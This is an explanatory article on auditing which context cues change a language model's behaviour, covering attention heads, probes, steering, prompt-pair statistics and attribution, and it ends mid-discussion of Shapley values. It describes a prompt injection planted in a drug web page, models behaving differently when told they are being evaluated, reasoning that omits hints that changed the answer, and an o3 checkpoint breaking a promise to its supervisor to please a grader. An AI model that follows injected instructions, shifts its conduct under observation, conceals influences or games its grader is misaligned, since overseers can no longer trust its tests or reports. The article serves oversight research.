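# Auditing which contextual cues a language model uses when deciding how to behave

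## What the audit asks, and how a model reads its context

A language model computes its answer from the text it receives, called its context or prompt, and details of that text can change how the model behaves. A cue is any part or property of the context that may have this effect, such as a remark suggesting that the conversation is a test, a statement about who the user is, or an instruction inside a document. An audit of contextual cues tries to establish which cues a particular behaviour depends on. This matters to anyone who relies on safety tests, because if a model behaves well only when its context suggests a test, its results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. It also matters to anyone who lets a model read web pages or e-mail from strangers, since that text may contain instructions that change the model's behaviour.

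Suppose a health service offers the public an AI assistant, and its standing instructions to the model include a note that safety researchers review a sample of conversations. A user who says they are a pharmacist writes that they think patients on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, can safely take ibuprofen every day, and asks the assistant to check this. The assistant's software fetches a web page on the two drugs, which contains an instruction for AI systems to report that no interaction is known. The model replies that the combination is safe, but daily ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and harm the kidneys.

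Several explanations fit. The model may have gone along with the pharmacist's opinion, which would be sycophancy, or agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. The profession may have mattered more than the opinion, or the opinion may have influenced the model only because it came from a pharmacist. If the sentence in the web page caused the reply, this is a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material the model processes, which it follows against the wishes of its principal (the person or company it acts for). Or perhaps no cue made a difference, because the model learned a falsehood in training and would give the same reply to the question alone. A correct reply would need explaining too. If the model had warned the pharmacist, it might have done so only because of the notice about researchers. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing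 it, whether or not it says so.

### Four claims about one cue

With the notice about researchers, four claims are easy to confuse: that the notice is in the prompt, that the model represents it, that an attention head retrieves it, and that the model's behaviour depends on it. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

The auditor can show that the notice is in the prompt by reading the prompt, and the only difficulty is getting all of it. A log of the user's messages would not contain the notice. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved material and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream. Some cues are also not stated in any particular phrase. For example, a task can look like a test because its details are too tidy.

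The model represents the notice if its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and producing an answer, carry information about the notice. An auditor can show this by training a classifier to tell from the activations alone which prompts contained the notice.

A claim about retrieval is narrower because it concerns a particular attention head, a unit that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The claim is that this head copies information from the notice to the place where the model is forming its answer. The auditor has to show where the head's attention goes, what it copies from there, and what changes when the head is ablated (removed or neutralised).

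The audit ultimately tests whether a model's behavior depends on a cue. A model conditions on a cue if, all else being equal, it behaves differently because the cue is there. To test this, the auditor changes only the cue and compares the model's answers. This requires no access to the model's internals, and internal readings from a single unaltered prompt cannot replace it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence in a similar way, using Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. In their example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there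 changes refusal under the tested conditions. That result still does not identify the refusal mechanism or show that the intervention would have the same effect against new attacks.

The top rung concerns what would have happened in a single conversation, such as whether the reply would have been a refusal if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues regard such counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In the pharmacist's case, finding that opinions like this one raise the rate of false reassurance across a set of prompts is different from finding that this opinion caused this reply, and an auditor should state which of the two they are claiming.

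### Tokens and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Before a transformer runs, software cuts the text into tokens, often whole words and sometimes fragments. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting attention heads, gives examples from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability". A cue is rarely exactly one token, so auditors usually work with stretches of the prompt, called spans, and give each span one score.

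Special tokens called role tags mark which text comes from the operator, which from the user and which from a tool such as a web search. Each role carries a degree of authority. Ye and colleagues describe the convention that a model should use tool output as information and never follow it as instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark, so the model has to learn in training to give that text the authority of its role.

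The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands of entries. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and writes back by addition. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the vectors after layer ℓ are

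$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention heads have written to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

Because these contributions add up, an auditor can split the final vector into the shares of individual heads and MLPs. It also means that a position soon holds much more than its own token. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related information at the position of that "a", which a map of the prompt coloured by token would not have shown. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the head's attention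 to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### One attention head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at the position where the model is working, and $x_j$ the vector at position $j$, which is either earlier or the same. The head multiplies these vectors by matrices it acquired in training and so produces three shorter ones:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_j = W_K x_j \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what the current position is to match. The key $k_j$ encodes what position $j$ offers for matching, and the value $v_j$ what the head would copy from there. The head then scores each position by the scaled dot product of query and key:

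$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, often 64 or 128. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of the two vectors has variance $d$, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that large scores push the next step into a region where gradients almost disappear and training slows down.

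That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum stops at position $i$ because the model masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Suppose the head can attend to only three positions, one in the review notice with a score of 2, one in the pharmacist's opinion with a score of 1, and one in the web page with a score of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights always sum to 1, raising the web page's score to 2 would lower the notice's weight to 0.42, even though the notice's score would still be 2.

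Finally the head averages the values by these weights, applies one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

In the example, the sum is 0.67 times the notice's value vector, plus 0.24 times the opinion's and 0.09 times the page's. If the notice's value vector were close to zero, the head would copy almost nothing from it despite the large weight. This is one of several reasons attention weights can mislead.

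Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head has two separable parts. The first, the QK circuit, is the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The score depends on the query and key matrices only through this product, which determines where the head attends. The second, the OV circuit, is the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. If a head's attention weights are recorded on one run and held fixed on a second, its output on the second run is a linear function of the vectors it reads. The separation is useful to an auditor because why a head attended to the notice and what it took from the notice are separate questions that need different tools.

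A model of modest size has about a thousand attention heads, and a single head can have several functions. One that Luger and colleagues examined attends from the second part of a split year to the first, from the second part of a split word to the first, and from one line break to the previous one. Earlier work had identified only the line-break function. An auditor who studies a head only on test-like prompts could similarly overlook its other functions and label it an "evaluation head".

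### Features, probes and steering

A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "this text is a test". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its label matches and strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour that goes with the concept.

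A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. An auditor might train one to distinguish activations from prompts with and without the review notice. High accuracy shows that the information is present and accessible, provided the probe isn't relying on a correlated feature, such as the extra length of prompts that contain the notice. The auditor can also train the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much accuracy it reaches through flexibility alone.

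Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. Researchers commonly subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set, then add a multiple of the difference while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes, the vector can influence that behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use, so a successful steering experiment does not show how the cue itself affects behaviour.

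*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares what a truthfulness probe reads in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, with what drives the model's behaviour. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They split its activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

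In the ablation test that followed, removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading about five times as much as the shared ones did. The contrast was weaker on statements held back from the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%. These results also come from one probe in one model, so the size of the gap will not carry over to other cues. But an auditor who had watched only the probe would have judged the wrong features important.

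A failed probe also does not show that a model ignores a cue. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In their middle layers, activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with one from another, changed the predicted count at positions where probes could recover little about the count.

### What attention retrieves, and what it leaves to other parts

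An attention head can fairly be said to retrieve information, since it matches a query against keys and brings back the values stored with them. For some heads, this description is almost literal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text, asked the model about it, and counted how often each head's strongest attention fell on the token the model was about to write. In every model family tested, roughly 3% to 6% of heads did this at least a tenth of the time. Masking about 50 of these heads brought every model's test score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did far less damage. One model that should have recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park fluently proposed a trip to the beach instead.

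Which heads count as retrieval heads depends on the criterion. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) selects heads by how much attention flows from the words of a question to the relevant passage, whether or not the model copies anything. In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this criterion were also among the top 32 by the copying criterion. Masking the new set nearly eliminated retrieval, even on the hidden-sentence test, where masking the copying heads had much less effect. The looser criterion is more relevant to cue audits because a model can become cautious after reading a review notice without repeating its words, and a search for copying would miss the heads that carry information from the notice.

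Attention is the only route between positions in a standard transformer. If the reply changes when the notice changes, some heads must have carried the difference, though perhaps many heads each carried a small share. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position. Much of the processing that turns "researchers review conversations" into a more guarded answer may happen in these layers, and so may the recall of facts. When Wu and colleagues had a model answer exam questions without written-out reasoning, masking its retrieval heads made hardly any difference, presumably because the answers came from knowledge stored in the MLP layers. The pharmacist's false reassurance could also come from what those layers store, in which case no head's attention to the opinion or the web page would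 explain it.

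## Showing that behaviour depends on a cue

An audit begins by testing whether a cue changes the model's answers. The auditor picks a behaviour that a grader can score, writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, samples answers to both versions and compares how often the behaviour occurs. This experiment comes first because if the cue, such as a notice about researchers, doesn't change the answers, a study of attention heads has no effect to explain.

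### Writing the prompt pairs

In the pharmacist's case, the behaviour could be "the reply warns that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril", which a grader can mark yes or no. "The reply is more careful" is too vague to grade this way. The behaviour's starting rate also has to leave room for the cue to change it. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared refusals of biology questions under several system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), from none at all to an explicit safety restriction. The restriction raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0% to 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate varied by only 5.6 points across all versions, but it never fell below 94.4%, so the effect of a cue that made the model more cautious would have been hard to detect.

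Deleting the notice also shortens the prompt and moves everything after the notice to an earlier position. A third version of the prompt helps control for these changes by replacing the notice with a sentence of similar length and tone, such as "Staff at the health service update these instructions every month." If this filler raises the rate of warnings as much as the notice does, the notice's content was not responsible for the increase. Moving the notice to the end of the instructions tests whether position matters.

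Some cues can also be reversed. If the pharmacist says the combination is dangerous instead of safe, any effect of the opinion should change direction, but any effect of the message's extra length should not. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) applies the same idea to bias by presenting each of 60 prompts twice, with the rating scale reversed the second time, so that a habit of agreeing is not mistaken for a view. The researchers excluded refusals before scoring the remaining answers. In a cue audit, this can distort the comparison, because if a cue changes how often the model refuses, the answers left with and without the cue will come from different sets of prompts. An audit should therefore count refusals as a separate outcome.

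Testing one phrasing of a cue is rarely enough. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) wrapped identical tasks in 36 different pairs of "this is a test" and "this is real use" text, and correlated a probe-based measure with model size for each pair. The correlation depended heavily on the wrapper, reaching +0.94 for one, and two published values fell within the spread. That experiment measured activations, but behavioural results could also depend on the wording. An auditor can write five or ten versions of the cue to see how much the result varies.

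The grader should not know which version of the prompt produced an answer, because graders respond to cues too. In *Context Over Content* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 became up to 9.8 points more lenient as a judge when told that the evaluation would determine how widely a model was deployed. In a pilot for *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a second model graded the answers, and the researchers first removed the text presenting each task as a safety evaluation or as live use. The choice of grader also matters. When the same paper relabelled its answers with another grader, Llama-Guard, four of five differences between models lost statistical significance.

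### How many answers

Suppose the model warns the pharmacist in 30% of replies without the notice, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 40%. For two independent sets of answers, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 answers per version. To detect a rise to 35%, the auditor would need about 1,370 per version.

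Pairing reduces the number of samples needed to detect an effect. Suppose an auditor runs 300 different questions, each once with the notice and once without. In 40 pairs, only the version with the notice produces a warning. In 20, only the version without it does, and in the other 240 the two versions agree. The difference is 20 out of 300, or 6.7 points. Because only the 60 disagreeing pairs add noise, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 11.7 points. If the auditor treated the same answers as two unrelated samples, with a base rate of 30%, the interval would run from about −0.9 to 14.2 points. That interval includes zero, so the auditor would have missed the effect.

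Sampling one prompt many times is useful but does not replace having many prompts. Fifty answers to each of twenty questions give a precise result for those questions but a poor one for pharmacists' questions in general. The confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole questions, with all their answers, rather than single answers.

Testing many cues raises the number of false alarms. Among 24 cues with no effect, about one will pass a 5% threshold by chance. Holm's correction sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 24, the next by 23 and so on, and stops at the first that no longer passes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) used it on 24 comparisons of how often models chose nuclear threat or use under different phrasings. For Claude, one change of phrasing moved the rate from 9.37% to 10.65%, with a p-value of 0.0047. This was the seventh-smallest p-value,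 so the correction multiplied it by 18, giving 0.0846, which is not significant. DeepSeek's rise from 15.75% to 24.01% remained significant by a wide margin. An auditor who plans for 24 tests by dividing the 5% threshold by 24 needs about 690 answers instead of the 353 above.

### Several cues at once

Testing the pharmacist's profession and opinion one at a time cannot show whether the opinion matters only because a pharmacist holds it. A factorial design tests every combination of the two cues: neither, profession only, opinion only, and both. Suppose false reassurance occurs in 10%, 12%, 20% and 45% of replies respectively. If the two cues' effects added up, the last figure would be 22%. The other 23 points are the interaction, which appears only when both cues are present.

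Cues can interact strongly, so an audit that changes one cue at a time can badly mispredict how a model responds to several together. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) had models choose between parties to a dispute while varying an occupational label and supporting documentation. Adding the cues' separate effects gave a predicted rate of 0.148 for Claude deciding for a party with a hand injury, but the observed rate was 0.695. For Llama, the predicted rate was 0.503 and the observed rate was 0.010.

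Combining every cue with every piece of content also shows whether the cue or the content changes the behaviour. *DeflectBench* (2026) put each of 80 claims into a request for a fallacious argument, framed in seven different ways. GPT-5.5 almost always refused when the user claimed to be running a political campaign and almost never refused when the request was framed as coaching, though the claims were the same.

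Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of versions to test, and detecting an interaction takes about four times as many answers as detecting an average effect of the same size. So auditors with dozens of candidate spans usually turn to methods that score many spans at once, though these require assumptions about how the effects combine.

### One note about evaluation, in three phases

Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, used most of these designs on a single cue, a system prompt note telling the model that this is an evaluation and that safety researchers will review its response and compare it with deployment behaviour. The control is the line "You are a helpful assistant." The paper is a single-author draft based on about 32,000 sampled answers, from eight models in the first phase and six in the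 other two.

The first phase covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and safety. The note did not detectably change refusals for any of the eight models, either overall or within a subject. But in a second set of runs, which also recorded the models' reasoning, Qwen3-235B refused safety prompts 22 points more often with the note, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused them 34 points less often.

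Those two figures cover only prompts where the model's reasoning did not mention the evaluation, with or without the note. This selects prompts by something the model did after reading the note, which can bias the comparison. The selection seems to matter little for Opus, since the ten excluded prompts imply a drop of about 40 points. The bigger problem is that the earlier runs made the same comparison for Opus on 125 safety prompts and found a change of zero, with an interval from −10 to +13 points. Jonnalagadda attributes the conflict to averaging across subjects, but that zero is for safety prompts alone. Some other difference between the runs, perhaps in how much the model reasoned before answering, probably contributed.

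In the second phase, Jonnalagadda crossed the note with other researchers' labels for 200 prompts, which marked each as coming from an evaluation or from real use. The note's average effect was within 1.5 points of zero in all six models. Models refused prompts labelled as evaluations 7.5 to 13 points more often, and the difference remained significant after Holm's correction in five models. But the labels were not randomly assigned, and Jonnalagadda acknowledges that evaluation prompts may cover more dangerous topics. This association therefore does not show that the models condition on a cue of being tested.

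The third phase split the note into its three clauses. Opus and Qwen each answered 297 alignment-related evaluation prompts under five conditions: the control, each clause alone, and the full note. The full note lowered refusals by 6.7 points in Opus (interval 3.0 to 10.4) and raised them by 5.4 points in Qwen (1.4 to 9.4). No single clause had a detectable effect in any of the six models. The estimated effects of the three clauses added up to −7.7 points for Opus and +5.1 for Qwen, close to the effects of the full note.

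The data barely constrain whether each clause contributes its own share of the effect, although Jonnalagadda calls the result "additive-compatible". For Opus, the interval for the gap between the full effect and the sum of the parts runs from −4.7 to +7.1 points, so the experiment could have missed an interaction as large as the whole effect. It also never tested two clauses together.

The finding that the effect had opposite signs in different models is the best supported, because the plan for the third phase was filed before the runs and the prompts were new. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a cue of being tested makes a model more cautious, and an average over models can hide effects in opposite directions. The evidence that the cue had no effect on the other four models is weaker, because each answered only 100 prompts and DeepSeek's estimate of +5.0 points was nearly as large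 as Qwen's.

### Changing what the model believes

A capable model may recognise a cue written into the prompt as part of a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by putting the cue's information into the model's training instead. They wanted to know whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores answers during reinforcement learning, when the grader rewards something different from what users or developers want.

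They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents the grader rewards a certain coding style and the company's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents the preferences are swapped. Neither set describes how any AI model behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both then do ordinary coding tasks that mention no preference, and the researchers compare how often each uses the style:

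$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate at which the model uses style $f$ in the copy that learned that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ does not. The logit, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, makes differences between rates near 0 or 1 comparable with differences between rates in the middle. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

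The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but the method is still less well tested for users.

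They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. It did so 9% of the time when they said the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions was about 4.2 in log-odds for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

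This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed about grading, at least in this task and a second one about falsifying logs. The method takes much more work than prompt pairs, because the auditor must be able to train the model and may need many copies. The coding-style experiment alone used 36 separately trained copies per checkpoint. Training may also change more than the intended belief. If it has no effect on behaviour, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the documents without recalling them during the task.

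### Why the model's own account is not enough

Asking a model which cues it used, or reading the reasoning it writes before answering, is easier than testing its behaviour, but can miss cues that changed the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. In those cases, the reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

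Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer before, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched its answer after a written hint, it acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and the claim about their earlier answer in 35.5%.

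The exact rates deserve little trust. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because these hints were more explicit. The results also depended on the grader. The rate of acknowledging the professor was 97.3% under a procedure that began with keyword matching, but 53.9% under a stricter grader that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, not just whether it mentioned one. The experiment also didn't include a filler sentence for comparison, so some switches may have happened by chance, in which case the model had no influence to disclose. Even so, auditors cannot rely only on a model's own account if it leaves out the cue in a tenth of cases, let alone a majority.

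An auditor who reads only a model's final answers would also miss most mentions of a hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a keyword search of nearly the same cases found the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4%, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 final answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the inputs to find influences that the model doesn't mention. Its automated procedure proposes attributes, varies them in hiring, loan and admissions cases, and flags those that change decisions without being given as a reason. It found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing, among others.

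A cue mentioned in the reasoning may not have caused the behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested this by editing the reasoning of eight open-weight models partway through, inserting or removing sentences about being tested, on four benchmarks of 500 prompts each. According to Jonnalagadda's summary, insertion had almost no effect on the answers (at most 0.06 on Cohen's scale, where 0.1 counts as small) and removal had a small one (at most 0.12). In Jonnalagadda's own data, an apparent link between mentioning the evaluation and refusing did not replicate. In the first sample, Qwen's refusals on safety prompts rose 22 points more where the note made it start mentioning the evaluation than where it did not. In a planned repeat with new prompts, the difference was −1.7 points.

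Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, did find an effect, using more specific sentences. They took reasoning in which Qwen3-32B had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence, and sampled 50 continuations for each of 52 harmful requests. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher when the new sentence said that the user might be testing the model's ability to refuse than when it was about following complex instructions. (Part of the results section gives the opposite direction, apparently because "compliance" was written for "refusal"; the abstract and discussion agree with the direction given here.) The sentence about testing refusal practically suggests refusing, and the requests came from a set chosen because they prompted the most talk of testing, so this result is compatible with the small average effects that Knecht and colleagues found.

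Removing such sentences was harder. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off just before one and let the model continue, it wrote another of the same kind in 66% of cases. Something earlier in the prompt or the reasoning was already leading the model to write such a sentence, and deleting the sentence didn't remove that influence.

### What a difference in behaviour leaves open

Suppose the notice about researchers raises the rate of warnings by seven points, the filler sentence does not, and the effect survives several rewordings. The auditor can then say that the model's warnings depend on the notice in questions like these, but not which part of the notice matters. It might be the word "safety", the prospect of review, or the mention of researchers, and Jonnalagadda's third phase shows that hundreds of prompts may be too few to separate the effects of three clauses.

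It is also unclear how the notice affects the answer. The notice may lead the model to infer that it is being tested, or it may only make medical risk more prominent. An attention head may copy information from the notice directly to the position where the answer forms, or the notice may first change the model's written reasoning, which then affects the answer. Each of these could produce the same seven points, but they predict different behaviour when an operator rewrites the notice or turns off the written reasoning.

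## Scoring the parts of a prompt

With the web page included, the pharmacist's prompt might be two hundred sentences long, and any of them could have affected the reply. Attribution methods narrow the search by scoring how much each span contributed to a chosen output. A high score for the review notice in one reply is a reason to test the notice with prompt pairs.

### What a score refers to

Two auditors can apply the same method to the same reply and get different scores without either making a mistake. *The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) traces such disagreements to five choices that researchers often leave unstated: which output they are explaining, which features may receive credit, what quantity they measure (such as a log-probability), what they hold fixed, and how the model generates text. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every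 earlier token may receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one, but if only the prompt may receive credit, most goes to "black".

Suppose the reply to the pharmacist begins "No interaction is known, so the combination is safe", and the auditor wants to know where "safe" came from. If every earlier token can receive credit, "No interaction is known" will probably get most of it and the web page very little. The auditor might conclude that the page had no influence, although the page's instruction could have caused the model to write "No interaction is known". This mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, comes from treating credit given to the model's own earlier tokens as if it measured the prompt's influence.

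Nguyen's remedy is to make only the prompt eligible and to explain the whole doubtful statement, leaving the text before it in place. This works less well when the model reasons in writing before it answers. If the review notice leads the model to write "this may be a test", and that sentence leads to a refusal, deleting the notice while keeping the sentence will barely change the probability of refusal, so the notice will score near zero. To measure the notice's whole effect, the auditor has to delete it and let the model write everything again, as in a test with prompt pairs. Most attribution methods re-score the existing reply instead, because that takes one run and no sampling.

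Another option is to trace credit backwards through the generated text to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) gives an example where the answer depended on sentences 2, 5 and 6 of the prompt. Direct attribution credited only sentence 5, while their method credited all three and the question. We can't tell from a handful of displayed examples how often this happens, but the mechanism applies to any model that works out an answer in steps.

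A span's score also depends on which output is measured. Researchers usually measure the probability of the exact reply, but an auditor wants to know about a behaviour such as refusing, which a model can word in many ways. A span that affects only the wording can therefore score high without affecting whether the model refuses. The auditor can avoid this by measuring the log-odds of refusal, estimated from graded samples or from the probabilities of tokens that begin a refusal.

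Nguyen's list doesn't specify what replaces a removed span. The auditor can delete the notice, replace it with filler, or mask it so that no head can attend to it and the other tokens keep their positions. The notice's score may differ among these three methods. Some cues have no tokens to delete. To score test-like formatting, such as lettered answer options, the auditor has to write a second version of the prompt with the same question in ordinary prose.

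### Deleting one span at a time

The simplest method, known as leave-one-out, removes each span in turn and records how much the chosen quantity $g$ falls:

$$s_i = g(\text{whole prompt}) - g(\text{prompt without span } i)$$

A prompt of two hundred sentences needs 201 runs, which is practical for one reply but not for thousands. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation. It replaces deletion with an adjustable masking level for each token, from fully present to fully masked, and uses derivatives along random combinations of these levels to estimate every single-deletion effect at once. An error of about $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ model evaluations, regardless of the prompt's length. This guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that the higher-order effects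 of changing the masking levels shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, were consistent with this assumption.

A faster calculation of single deletions does not help if single deletions are the wrong thing to calculate. Take an invented prompt with two signs of a test, a review notice and test-like formatting:

| The prompt contains | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
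|---|---|---|
| Notice and formatting | 2.0 | 88% |
| Notice only | 1.9 | 87% |
| Formatting only | 1.9 | 87% |
| Neither | −0.5 | 38% |

Removing both cues lowers the probability of refusal by 50 percentage points, but removing either one alone lowers the log-odds of refusal by only 0.1. The cues are redundant, because either one is enough to produce nearly the whole effect. An auditor who removes one cue at a time will give each a score of 0.1 and might report that signs of a test hardly matter. If ordinary users' prompts contain neither cue, a safety test that contains both will badly overstate how often the model refuses those users.

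A cue's average effect with and without the other cue is a better measure of its importance. Adding the notice raises the log-odds by 2.4 when the formatting is absent and by 0.1 when it is present, which averages to 1.25. The formatting also scores 1.25, and the two scores add up to the full difference of 2.5.

For more than two spans, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings, extends this average. In the form given in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, the score of span $i$ among $n$ spans is

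$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all spans, and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out span $i$. The fraction gives each size of subset the same total weight. Twenty spans have about a million subsets, so in practice researchers sample random orders for adding the spans. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to shorten prompts, reports that single deletion is a reasonable choice when compute is limited but is less accurate and robust.

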